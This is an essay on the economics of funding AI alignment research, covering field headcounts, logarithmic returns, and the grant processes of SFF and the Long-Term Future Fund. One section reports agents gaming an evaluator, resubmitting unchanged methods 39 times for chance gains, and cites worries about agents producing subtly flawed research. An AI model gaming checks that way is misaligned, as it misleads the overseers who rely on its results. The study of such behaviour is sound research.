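Freeman and Van Reenen blame the speed of the increase for at least part of the disappointing result. They argue that disruption rises more than proportionately with the size of an expansion, so setting up five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as setting up one. If disruption rises with the square of the number of laboratories opened in a year, opening five in one year causes 25 units of disruption, while opening one a year for five years causes 5 in total.

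A sudden increase in funding can also raise pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) points out that most research spending goes on salaries. Because the number of scientists changes little in the short run, much of any increase in government funding goes to higher wages. Using US survey data, he found that government research spending raised wages significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers. The journalist Postrel reports in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, saw no such rise, which makes it more likely that the government money caused the increase.

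Goolsbee concludes that ordinary estimates of how well research funding works may be 30% to 50% too high. A measured return of $3 per dollar would then really be $2.00 to $2.30. Private firms have to pay the higher wages too, so they do less research of their own.

Such estimates describe the short run, since better pay should eventually draw more people into science. Higher prices also seem to have absorbed only a small part of the money when the NIH budget doubled. The budget rose by 76% after adjusting for general inflation and by 66% after adjusting for inflation in biomedical research costs, a difference of about 6% in what a dollar could buy. Foreign postdocs probably helped hold wages down. A small field can similarly recruit from larger neighbouring fields, as long as the newcomers don't need years of specialised training.

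Rising salaries give a funder another reason to spend early. Suppose salaries are the only cost in the invented field with the five-year deadline, and they rise by 10% a year. Measured at today's salaries, the total at the deadline is about $3.2 billion instead of $3.7 billion. A dollar spent this year buys 95 cents' worth of work at today's salaries, and a dollar spent in the fifth year buys 65 cents' worth. Investing the dollar at 5% until the fifth year would raise that only to 79 cents' worth, so the funder would do better to spend it now.

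## Does alignment research fit a logarithmic curve?

Alignment research has been growing almost as fast as the hypothetical field with the five-year deadline. Headcounts are the best record of its inputs because nobody publishes a reliable funding total.

### Researchers and money

The most detailed count comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that estimates the number of staff at each organisation. It estimates that technical AI safety grew from about 300 full-time equivalents in 2022 to about 600 in September 2025, spread across 67 active organisations. Technical AI safety is a slightly wider category than alignment research. About 125 of the 600 work at organisations that mainly do evaluations, security or forecasting. Another 500 people work on policy, governance and advocacy.

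A doubling in three years is growth of 26% a year. The post's curve, fitted to the years since 2010, gives 21%. This is probably too low because the data count each organisation's present staff from the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers appear from 2010. One reader who knew the field in 2015 recalled at most 30 people working on catastrophic risk from AI, and growth from 30 to 600 in ten years is 35% a year.

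If the field has grown steadily by 21% a year, the total work to date is 5.8 times the latest year's, or about 3,500 researcher-years, and it doubles every 3.6 years. At 35%, the total is 3.9 times the latest year's, or about 2,300 researcher-years, and it doubles every 2.3 years. Assuming a researcher-year costs $300,000, the field has spent roughly $0.7 billion to $1 billion. Computing costs at the large AI companies could make the true figure much higher.

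### What belongs in the total

Several readers thought the count was too low. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, said the center had 18 technical safety staff, not 10, and pointed out that many academics do safety work without belonging to a safety organisation. Another noticed that the post had revised its figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the present count might be 50% to 100% too low. That inference is weak, because part of the revision came from the new assumption about staff in early years.

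The count is especially uncertain for the AI companies. The post puts the combined number of technical safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta at 90. This excludes employees who work on safety only some of the time, and including them could raise the number considerably.

University research could add even more. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a forum post from 2020, starts from an estimated 84,000 to 103,000 academics working on AI and asks how much of their work also helps with alignment. Its formula is

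relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of AI work that improves capabilities, S is the share on the safety of present systems, CS is the share of capabilities work that also helps present safety, and SL is the share of present safety work that also helps to control much more advanced AI. Suppose these are 80%, 5%, 5% and 20%. The relevant share is then 1.8%, or about 1,600 of 90,000 academics. The post counts a unit of this work as worth only a fifth of a unit aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of about 320 researchers. At the time, only 37 of the people posting on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site, were known to work on the subject full-time.

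The 320 depends mostly on SL, which nobody has measured. If SL is 5%, the figure falls to 80. Critics of the post thought that a discount of 80% was too small, because people working on a different problem rarely help with the hardest parts of alignment. One guessed that groups focused on AI safety did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. Another remarked that nobody would call animal welfare well funded just because universities have large departments that study animals.

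The table shows how these choices affect the value of the next dollar. It assumes that every group has grown at the same rate and that doubling the total is worth the same whatever it includes.

| What the total includes | Full-time equivalents | Value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety without evaluations, security and forecasting | 480 | 125% |
| Technical safety as counted | 600 | 100% |
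| The same, if the four companies have 300 researchers instead of 90 | 810 | 74% |
| Technical safety plus academic work that makes up 30% of the combined value | 860 | 70% |
| Technical safety plus policy | 1,100 | 55% |
| Technical safety, if the true number is twice the count | 1,200 | 50% |

The highest and lowest values differ by a factor of 2.5, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. Historical data could not show which row is right, because groups that grow at the same rate all double at the same time.

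Carl Shulman, who has long written about AI risk, gives a reason to leave most academic work out. He thinks people focused on catastrophic risk attend to whole categories of activity that others do not try, and that this work "has its own diminishing returns curve". If so, a thousand more papers on general machine learning would not use up the best projects in, say, detecting deception by AI systems. The argument is strongest for topics that only safety researchers study, and weaker for topics such as robustness and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), where academics and safety groups may be competing for the same discoveries.

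### Dividing the whole field's success by its headcount

In 2022 Jordan Taylor, a doctoral student considering a career in AI safety, posted an estimate of how much good one researcher could expect to do. In scenarios where advanced AI would otherwise cause a disaster, Taylor gave the alignment community a 10% chance of preventing it, then divided that chance by the number of people expected to work in the field.

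A commenter replied that this was an average. With 500 people, the community's chance of success would be much more than half its chance with 1,000, so the next researcher should add less than the average one. The commenter suggested modeling the chance of success so that, within some range, each doubling of the field's cumulative, quality-adjusted effort cuts the risk by a fixed percentage.

With the commenter's values, the correction was small. Suppose the field will have 1,000 researchers. Taylor's method credits each of them with 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction. If a second thousand would cut the risk by 5 to 10 percentage points, each of them would add 0.005 to 0.01 points on average. The two estimates are close because the commenter expected one more doubling to achieve at least half of what Taylor attributed to the entire field.

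The gap between average and marginal returns is much wider if the field's success took many doublings of spending. Suppose a field has spent $2 billion and cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, one point per doubling.

Average return: 10 points ÷ 2,000 = 0.005 points per $1 million

Marginal return: 1 point ÷ (0.69 × 2,000) = 0.0007 points per $1 million

The past ten points cost $2 billion in total, an average of $200 million each, and the next point will cost another $2 billion. A donor who used the average would overestimate the value of the next million dollars sevenfold. The factor is seven rather than ten because the first dollars spent on the next point buy more than the last. If the results matter only at some deadline, the calculation should replace the $2 billion spent so far with the total spent by that date.

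Taylor accepted the point and added a correction to the spreadsheet. It assumes that each new researcher contributes less than the one before by a constant factor, which the user sets by estimating the chance of success if the field were half its size. If half the researchers would have 80% of the current chance of success, the marginal researcher adds 18% as much as the average one on Taylor's curve, and 29% as much on a logarithmic curve fitted to the same estimate. The curves differ more over a large expansion. Doubling the field raises its chance of success by about 6% of its present value on Taylor's curve and by 20% on the logarithmic one, so an estimate of the effect of halving the field is little help in deciding whether to double it.

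A second commenter objected to the whole exercise, arguing that the field had far fewer than 500 people at the time, so a newcomer's contribution should, if anything, be above Taylor's figure. This would be true if the newcomer's early work drew in other people or could not be postponed. Otherwise, the newcomer adds only the last project completed before the deadline.

The same commenter doubted that anyone could write down how talent turns into success. One brilliant researcher might be a hundred times better than everyone else and still fail alone, while an organisation built around that person might succeed. Someone with this view might think the present field has almost no chance but a hundred times as many good people would have a fair one. A curve with one point per doubling can't represent that belief, because a hundredfold increase would add only 6.6 points.

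Taylor also considered whether a few people do most of the important work. If so, a newcomer who doesn't yet know their own ability should expect to contribute the mean of the distribution, which is far above the median. This correctly accounts for differences between people, but the correction is still needed because even a newcomer of average ability takes up a project that the existing researchers left undone.

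### Why the curve might fit

A logarithmic curve is most plausible for a field with many separate problems of widely varying difficulty, and alignment research partly fits that description. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies ten undesirable behaviours in language models, including sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document) and reward hacking (exploiting a measure of success without doing what the user wanted). Researchers can make progress on one of these problems without first solving the others.

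The difficulty of alignment problems probably ranges over orders of magnitude. Chen and colleagues could test a remedy for each behaviour after about 30 minutes of training on one processor. They expect harder failures to appear only when AI systems work on a task for days. One three-day test takes as long as 144 half-hour tests, and a rare failure would require repeating it.

Researchers also seem to take easier problems first. Public benchmarks already exist for deception under pressure and for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Progress is much harder to measure on scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check.

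We can also treat the field as a single problem of unknown difficulty. If the cost of making advanced AI safe is equally likely to lie in any of four orders of magnitude, each doubling of total spending within that range adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success. If failure carries a 13% risk of catastrophe, each doubling then lowers the risk by about one percentage point, as in the $2 billion example.

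The logarithmic model's weakest assumption here is that the benefit of solving a problem is unrelated to its difficulty. An AI system that flatters its users is annoying and sometimes harmful, but a catastrophe is more likely to come from an advanced system that deceives its developers in ways they can't detect. If most of the risk lies in the hardest problems, later doublings of funding should be worth more than earlier ones, and the return on the next dollar should fall more slowly than the model predicts.

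### Reasons the curve might not fit

A young field may have increasing returns, as Wagner-Döbler's data on early mathematics and physics suggest. Most researchers can't do much until the field has shared tools such as benchmarks. One forum commenter guessed that returns to AI safety were logarithmic almost from the start, perhaps with some increasing returns over the first $100 million or the first 100 people. The field is now well past both, but some of its branches are not. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists about a dozen people at organisations devoted to AI control, which tries to prevent harm even from models working against their developers. It lists only four at an organisation devoted to theoretical safety research, though others work on both topics elsewhere. A donor might therefore find increasing returns within a branch even if the field as a whole has diminishing ones.

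A few researchers or ideas may account for most of the progress. The 2020 post lists nine examples of useful academic work spanning two decades, but ranks two ideas from the safety community's 2019 output alone as more significant. Under Charles Jones's model of research as a search for the best idea, such a skewed distribution suggests that returns follow a power law. But the model assumes that new researchers draw ideas from the same distribution as existing ones. If the most able people entered the field first, later recruits would find outstanding ideas less often, and returns would diminish faster.

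Success may also have a threshold. An almost secure system may be no safer than an insecure one if an advanced AI can find the remaining hole. Uncertainty about the threshold smooths the expected curve, as Cotton-Barratt's single-problem argument shows, but the smoothed curve isn't always logarithmic. For example, it wouldn't be logarithmic if researchers had to solve three independent problems and the chance of solving each rose by 10 percentage points with every doubling of the field's resources.

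| Total resources | Chance of solving each problem | Chance of solving all three | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.8% | |
| 2 | 30% | 2.7% | 1.9 points |
| 4 | 40% | 6.4% | 3.7 points |
| 8 | 50% | 12.5% | 6.1 points |

Although each problem has logarithmic returns, each doubling of funding at first produces nearly twice the gain of the one before. The return per dollar therefore falls by only about a fifth between the first doubling and the third, whereas under logarithmic returns it would fall by three quarters. A funder who believes that safety requires solving every problem should expect returns to fall much more slowly than in the logarithmic model, at least while success is unlikely.

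Old work can lose its value when AI methods change. The 2020 post's estimates assume that advanced AI will resemble present systems, and if it doesn't, techniques designed for language models may be useless. One can model this by shrinking the stock of research each year, as economists do with a firm's R&D capital. If a field grows by 21% a year and a fifth of its past work becomes obsolete annually, the useful stock is 46% of everything spent. A dollar spent just before a deadline is worth 2.2 times as much as in the model without obsolescence. A dollar spent five years earlier is worth 0.7 times as much, because only a third of its results are still useful. Trained researchers and general auditing tools should stay useful longer than a remedy for one model, so the right rate of obsolescence varies between projects.

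Some work cannot be done in parallel. If a research programme needs five one-year experiments, and each depends on the one before, no amount of money will finish it in three years. The logarithmic model leaves out this limit, but funders can still use it for work that people can divide up, provided they check that the steps that must be done in order fit in the time available.

Perhaps the most serious worry is that researchers have no plan of attack on the central problem, which is one of the exceptions Kwa allows. If nobody knows how to align a system much more capable than people, the next doubling of funding may achieve almost nothing. Researchers do have proposals, which makes the problem unlike teleportation. The 2020 post cites a review of 11, six of which rely on transparency, the ability to inspect what a model has learned. Those six could fail together, in which case funding them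 all would give much less protection than funding six unrelated approaches. A cautious funder could apply the logarithm to the share of the risk that existing approaches might plausibly reduce, and assume no returns on the rest until someone finds a way to start.

### What AI research labour does to the curve

All of these arguments are about human researchers, but AI agents now do some of the research. Chen and colleagues tested how well they do it. For each of the ten behaviours, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small open model. Each agent proposed a method, wrote it up, trained the model and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents could read one another's results.

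The score was the share of the gap that the new method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect result, combined over three to five benchmarks. The evaluator rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. To catch methods that merely suited the visible benchmarks, Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark per behaviour from the agents.

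The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

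The comparison was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could learn from each result, whereas the people submitted ideas without testing them. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 methods, while people proposed about four per behaviour. If all the ideas came from one exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the best of 150 would have an expected quality of 5.6 and the best of four about 2.1. The agents could therefore have won just by making more attempts.

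However, running many attempts is cheap. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents cost at most $960 for 48 hours, not counting the processors they use for training. Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for eight hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without.

They also tried the approach on a much stronger model. In about 60 hours, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 ways of retraining an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best reached 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already received some alignment training, so the 65% was not entirely due to the agent's work.

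If an hour of an agent's work replaces an hour of a person's, the curve keeps its shape and the field moves along it faster. Suppose the field has already spent $2 billion, and each doubling of total spending cuts the risk by one point. Spending another $0.4 billion this year would then cut the risk by 0.26 points. If agents made this year's work ten times as productive, that spending would be equivalent to $4 billion and would cut the risk by 1.6 points. The same amount of work next year would cut it by only 0.7 points, because the total would already have tripled to the equivalent of $6 billion. A permanent jump in productivity therefore speeds up progress at first, but progress then slows unless productivity keeps rising.

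The gain is smaller if agents can do only some of the tasks. Suppose every project needs a fixed mix of tasks, agents do their share instantly and at no cost, and people do the rest.

| Share of researchers' time that agents replace | Largest possible rise in output | Risk reduction if the whole total rises that much |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1 point |
| 80% | 5 times | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.3 points |
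| 99% | 100 times | 6.6 points |

People may still be doing the most important part of the work, which is building and checking the benchmarks. When the agents improved a model on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so they needed several good benchmarks for each behaviour. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that such benchmarks can measure.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that many important tasks in alignment research lack clear tests and are hard to supervise. Even if no AI agent is trying to sabotage the work, agents could produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then wrongly believe that the next model was safe. A thousand studies with the same flaw would be no better than one, and might be worse if they persuaded a company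 to release a dangerous system. The benefit would then fall as research increased, whereas in the logarithmic model it always rises.

The evidence from Chen and colleagues doesn't refute this, because they had benchmarks to check the work against, and Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with research that has none. The monitor Chen and colleagues used found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the methods they reported came from a confirmed attempt to cheat.

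Automation also changes the value of human research done today. If agents will multiply total research tenfold before the deadline, a study they could easily reproduce is worth about a tenth as much as it would be without them. A benchmark that lets agents work on a new kind of failure could be worth more than before, because they could then do a great deal of cheap work on a problem they could not otherwise attempt.

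### Data that would test the model

Chen and colleagues plot the agents' best score so far against the number of methods tried, which is probably the closest thing to a measured curve of alignment progress against effort. The best score rises steadily for all ten behaviours, but this can't show that the curve is logarithmic. The best score so far can never fall, even if the attempts are random, and scores can't exceed 1. Later methods tended to score higher than earlier ones, so the improvement came from learning as well as luck.

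A better test would use many more behaviours and record how much effort it takes to fix each one to a set standard on a benchmark the agents never see. If difficulties are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, raising the effort per behaviour from 10 to 100 attempts should fix about as many new behaviours as raising it from 100 to 1,000. A power law with an elasticity of 0.5 would predict about three times as many from the second increase as from the first. Because agents are cheap to run, researchers could cover a range of this size in weeks, whereas the human field, at 21% growth, takes 12 years to increase its total tenfold.

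Such an experiment would measure returns only for problems that have benchmarks. To learn about the rest of the field, someone would have to record the effort spent on each branch every year, using fixed definitions and counting company teams and computing costs. They would also have to run the same hidden audits on each new generation of models. The audits would have to separate the effect of alignment research from that of general capability, since a more capable model may follow instructions better or hide its failures better.

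Training programmes offer a way to measure what an extra researcher adds. Applications to the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, which pairs newcomers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, so it turns away many applicants who are close to the cutoff. Comparing their later work with that of applicants who narrowly got in would show what a place in the programme adds, though, as with NIH grants, some of those turned away would enter the field another way.

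Funders would still have to judge how much a lower rate of sycophancy or deception on a benchmark reduces the chance of a catastrophe, because none of these data would measure that. Forecasters could at least state the risk they expect at several levels of total spending, such as $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, and revise their answers as audit results came in. Their answers would show whether they expect each doubling of spending to reduce the risk by the same amount.

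## How can a funder estimate what the next dollar for alignment research buys?

Funders of alignment research have to decide on applications, so they ask someone to judge what a particular extra sum would pay for. They seldom fit a curve to the whole field.

### Curves drawn by recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends grants to the investor Jaan Tallinn, mostly for work on AI risk. According to *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations*, Tallinn developed the fund's method, the "S-process" (S stands for simulation), with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. Grant evaluators, called recommenders, draw a curve for each applicant that shows how valuable another dollar would be once the applicant has received a given amount. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to decide how much money each should direct.

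The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in 2021 and 2024, explains how the curves become grants in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* (2024). The recommenders take turns, and at each turn the software gives $1,000 of one recommender's budget to the applicant where that recommender values the next dollar most, given what everyone has allocated so far. It stops when the budgets run out.

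Suppose a recommender has $300,000 for two applicants. The value of a dollar to a laboratory starts at 10 and falls in a straight line to zero at $500,000. The value to a theory group starts at 6 and falls in a straight line to zero at $600,000. The software gives the first $200,000 to the laboratory, which lowers the value of another dollar there to 6. It then divides the other $100,000 so that another dollar stays equally valuable to both, which leaves the laboratory with $233,000 and the theory group with $67,000. Another dollar is then worth 5.3 to either. But the theory group would get $20,000 of the next $30,000, because the value of a dollar there falls half as fast.

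The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has published this kind of calculation with real curves. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports simulations of who would have received more if the budget had been $5 million or $15 million larger. The table compares some of the results with the grants SFF recommended in the round, which include pledges to match other donors' gifts.

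| Organisation | Recommended in 2025 | Share of an extra $5m | Share of an extra $15m |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,607,000 | $30,000 | $160,000 |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| FAR AI | $919,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| METR | $548,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $100,000 | $450,000 |
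| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | none listed | $360,000 | $510,000 |

The AI Futures Project received 6% of the round's $34.3 million but would have received only 0.4% of the next $5 million. A donor who added to the round by copying its grants would have divided the money very differently than the recommenders would have. The last column is less reliable than the one before it because Tallinn's curves covered only the first $5 million and SFF had to extrapolate the rest.

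As with the theory group, an organisation gets a large share of new money if its curve falls slowly near the cutoff, even though its next dollar is worth about the same as any other organisation's. The extra amounts therefore don't rank organisations by quality.

The curves also don't measure returns in any external unit. If a recommender multiplied all their values by ten, their grants would stay the same. The curves can therefore help decide which of these applicants should get the next dollar, but not whether Tallinn should give it to any of them or keep it.

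The recommenders who draw the curves have little time. Zvi had well over 100 applications to evaluate and about $1 million depending on his decisions. He read most applications once and rarely spent more than an hour on the phone with even the promising applicants. He was most confident when someone he trusted vouched for a project, and he admits that this favours insiders. The method also affects how much applicants ask for. In 2021, recommenders could set only the value of the first dollar, the amount at which money stopped being useful, and how the curve bent in between, so an applicant who asked for $500,000 found it easier to get the first $100,000. By 2024, recommenders could draw the curve in straight segments, which let them value the first $100,000 highly and the rest at almost nothing.

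The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund, so its grants don't represent the group's average opinion, according to the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). This helps unusual ideas that a committee would reject, but it also favours projects that someone has overestimated. If twelve recommenders make independent errors, typically by a factor of two, the highest of their estimates will be about three times too high. Discussion among the recommenders should reduce this error, as should the "synthetic mean recommender", a simulated thirteenth member that uses the average of all the curves. In 2025, however, that member directed only $3.6 million, according to the *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

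The process is much the same in 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20 million to $40 million, including themed rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. To be sure of consideration, an applicant must first receive a speculation grant, a small early payment, from one of a separate group of evaluators. Recommenders must skim all of these applications but don't have to evaluate each one fully, so they may still base many of their curves on a quick reading.

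### Applications near the cutoff

The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants, often to individuals, to reduce catastrophic risks. In 2023, two of its staff, Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh, described what it would fund at different budgets. They wanted to correct donors who assume their money pays for a charity's average work, or even its best.

One fund manager scores each application from −5 to +5, and others may add scores. The fund makes the grant if the average score exceeds a threshold. Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and added up their costs, starting with the highest-scoring, as in the wheat programme. He and Zhang then drew applications at random from each budget level, and Zhang combined them into fictional examples.

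| Budget for six months | Threshold | Example of a grant that the budget below would not cover |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | | A year's stipend for a computer science PhD to study new ways in which advanced models fail ($55,000) |
| $1 million | | A year's stipend for a machine learning PhD to develop a new approach to interpretability ($120,000) |
| $5 million | 2.5 | Nine months' support for a recent master's graduate to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
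| $7.5 million | 2.0 | A year's grant for a PhD whose earlier training grant had produced little, to try theoretical research ($85,000) |
| $10 million | below 2.0 | Travel for a student to present an alignment paper that the managers don't think matters much ($2,000) |

The threshold at the time was 2.9, which put the next dollar somewhere between the second and third rows. It had been 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 until July 2023. It rose because donations fell while the fund received more and better applications. The return on the fund's next dollar therefore rose in less than a year without any change in how the managers worked.

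These examples let donors judge the marginal grants, but they don't show how fast the return falls. Managers score carefully only near the threshold, where the score affects the decision, and a project that scores 4 isn't necessarily twice as good as one that scores 2. One reader also noticed that a random draw of grants gives too much weight to small ones. The fund's grants mostly ran from about $2,000 to $169,000, and a donor cares about where the typical dollar goes, not the typical grant. The examples for budgets above $5 million are the least certain, because the fund had never spent $7.5 million in six months under the old threshold. With $10 million, the managers might have looked for better projects or saved the money instead.

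Later updates describe only grants near the funding cutoff. In November 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund listed some of the most promising grants it had recently turned down, such as $25,000 for alignment research on a language model that plays chess. The fund's *The grant decision boundary* describes projects the fund had narrowly accepted or rejected, and says that new donations would pay for work of similar or slightly lower quality. These examples are the right ones for someone giving $50,000, but a $5 million donation would soon fund all the projects that had narrowly missed out, so a donor giving that much should expect a lower return.

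### What charities say they would do with more money

Many charities publish plans for how they would use extra donations, and the Effective Altruism Forum has encouraged this during its annual fundraising season. Giving What We Can's *Election Candidate* includes the Long-Term Future Fund's pitch in the forum's donation election, which points donors to the fund's examples of marginal grants. Some grantmakers ask for the same information. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund considers how an applicant would use additional funding as well as how cost-effective its existing work is.

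A charity usually knows more than anyone else about its next project, but it also has a reason to present its most attractive one. Suppose a research group with a $1 million budget asks for $100,000 to build a tool for auditing AI models. If the tool is its top priority, the group would build it even without the donation and cut something else, so the donation pays for whatever would have been cut, perhaps a workshop. A donor can find this out by asking what the group would drop if its income were $100,000 lower and what it would add if it were $100,000 higher.

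### A funding bar

Coefficient Giving declines to fund grants whose return falls below a bar. In 2022, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, the tentative bar for its health and wellbeing grants was 1,000, according to Davidson, on a scale where a dollar for someone on $50,000 a year counts as 1. His estimate for general research was 45, less than a twentieth of the bar. He still thought some work on science policy or skilled immigration would clear it, because a successful campaign can affect far more research than its budget could fund.

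The bar is the return the funder would get by spending the same money on its other projects. The funder's staff judge both the bar and the return on the grant. They could overestimate the grant by comparing the charity's average return with the bar, since a charity with an average return of 2,000 and an elasticity of 0.3 returns only 600 on its next dollar.

A bar from global health would also do little to help a funder choose between alignment grants. At a bar of 1,000, a $1 million grant has to do as much good as giving $1 billion to people who earn $50,000. Suppose that saving a life is valued at $2 million and that an AI catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. The grant would then clear the bar if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by one in 16 million. In the earlier example, where a field had spent $2 billion and each doubling cut the risk by one percentage point, the next $1 million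 lowers the risk by about one in 140,000, which is more than 100 times what the bar requires. If those numbers were right, nearly every competent project would pass and the funder would run out of money. The useful bar would then be the return on the weakest alignment grant the funder can afford, and finding it would still require comparing applications with each other.

### Why the margin differs between lines of work

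The value of the next dollar varies widely within alignment research, and a single estimate hides this. Some donors would give very little to experiments that need a lot of computing power, because AI companies already run many and because tests on today's models may not show what happens after a sudden jump in ability. Others worry that researchers spend large sums on single experiments with much less scrutiny than they give to hiring. Defenders of these experiments reply that a researcher's time usually costs far more than the computing, so a project worth paying a salary for is also worth $10,000 for experiments.

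The first objection combines two claims. Suppose that companies and donors together have spent $500 million on large experiments and $25 million on theory. If doubling either amount would reduce the risk equally, the next dollar does 20 times as much good if spent on theory rather than experiments. If doubling spending on experiments would reduce the risk 20 times as much as doubling spending on theory, the next dollar does equal good in both. So donors who agree about what the companies spend can still disagree about where to give if they disagree about how much experiments can teach.

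The companies' spending also matters less if they don't run the same experiments or don't publish the results. An outside group that checks a company's claims about its own model isn't repeating the company's work, even if it uses similar methods. Paying for another routine test of a public model is more likely to duplicate existing work.

The defenders' reply holds for small sums. When a researcher costs $300,000 a year, $10,000 of computing is worth buying if it raises their output by more than about 3%. But computing at $50,000 a month costs $600,000 a year, which triples the cost of the project. It would have to triple the researcher's output to match the gain from hiring two more equally good researchers.

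Even within one training programme, it can be hard to say who the marginal recruit is. In a discussion of *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, someone from the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme defended an estimate of its value against the objection that the last scholar admitted is worth less than the typical one. They replied that mentors choose their own scholars by very different criteria, so the programme doesn't admit people in a single order of ability. If it did, they said, the marginal scholar might be worth less than 80% of the typical one. More money might pay for another mentor, whose first choice could be as good as anyone already there, or for an extra place with an existing mentor, which would probably go to someone weaker.

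### When another funder would have paid

As with the barley project, a grant that another funder would have made is worth whatever that funder does with the money it saves. In the example of the laboratory and the theory group, suppose a second recommender gives the theory group $200,000 before the first recommender begins. The value of a dollar there drops to 4, so the first recommender now gives all $300,000 to the laboratory. The theory group ends up with only $133,000 more than it would have had without the second recommender, and the laboratory gains the other $67,000.

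Speculation grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) sometimes completely displace money it would have given later. SFF says it deducts the early payment from what the organisation wins in the main round, so an organisation that gets $100,000 early and is later recommended for $500,000 receives $500,000 in total. The early payment still does some good if it lets the work start months sooner.

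Recommenders try to anticipate when a grant would displace money from other donors. Zvi thought highly of METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, but put a low value on giving it a large grant because it was well known outside the usual circle of donors and its budget was outgrowing SFF's. He preferred to keep money for groups that would struggle to raise it elsewhere. He also marked down training programmes, partly because he expected others to favour them. He was right about his colleagues in the case of the scholars programme, which received $639,000 from the six recommenders on the main track and nothing from the three on his.

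This strategy fails if every funder expects another to pay. A year later, METR would have received the largest share of an extra $15 million of any organisation on SFF's list, so the recommenders evidently didn't think other funders had met its needs. Funders can avoid the problem by telling each other what they plan to give.

The value of a matching offer depends on what the matching funder would otherwise have done with its money. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the Long-Term Future Fund $2 for every $1 from other donors. If Open Philanthropy would otherwise have wasted the $2, a donor's dollar had three times its usual effect. If the alternative use of the $2 was half as good, the donor's dollar had twice its usual effect. If Open Philanthropy would have spent the $2 equally well elsewhere, or given it to the fund anyway, the match added nothing. Zhang and Parikh therefore told readers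 to give elsewhere if they knew of an option that was better by some factor between one and three, depending on how they valued Open Philanthropy's money.

### From a verdict on the past to the next dollar

A funder often starts with a retrospective judgement, such as a panel's view of what a research agenda has achieved. Suppose an agenda cost $50 million and the panel credits it with 10 units of benefit, which might be hundredths of a percentage point of risk. The average return is 0.2 units per $1 million. If the elasticity is 0.3, the next $1 million brings 0.06 units. If others would have covered 40% of a new grant, it directly adds only 0.036 units, plus whatever they do with the $400,000 they save. In general,

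net return = average × elasticity × (1 − share covered) + share covered × return on freed money

If each freed dollar does half as much good as this agenda's next dollar, the freed money returns 0.03 units per $1 million. That adds 0.012 units and brings the total to 0.048. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Base value | Range tried | Net return per $1m | Highest ÷ lowest |
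|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit credited to the agenda | 10 units | 3 to 30 units | 0.023 to 0.120 | 5.3 |
| Elasticity | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.024 to 0.096 | 4.0 |
| Cost of the agenda | $50m | $100m to $40m | 0.030 to 0.057 | 1.9 |
| Share that others would cover | 40% | 80% to 0% | 0.036 to 0.060 | 1.7 |
| Return on freed money | 0.03 | 0 to 0.06 | 0.036 to 0.060 | 1.7 |

The credited benefit matters most because a panel could easily overestimate or underestimate it by a factor of three. The elasticity matters next most. It could exceed 1, well above the range in the table, for a young agenda whose researchers are still building their tools. The cost is easier to establish, although counting unpaid help from company staff or free computing could double it.

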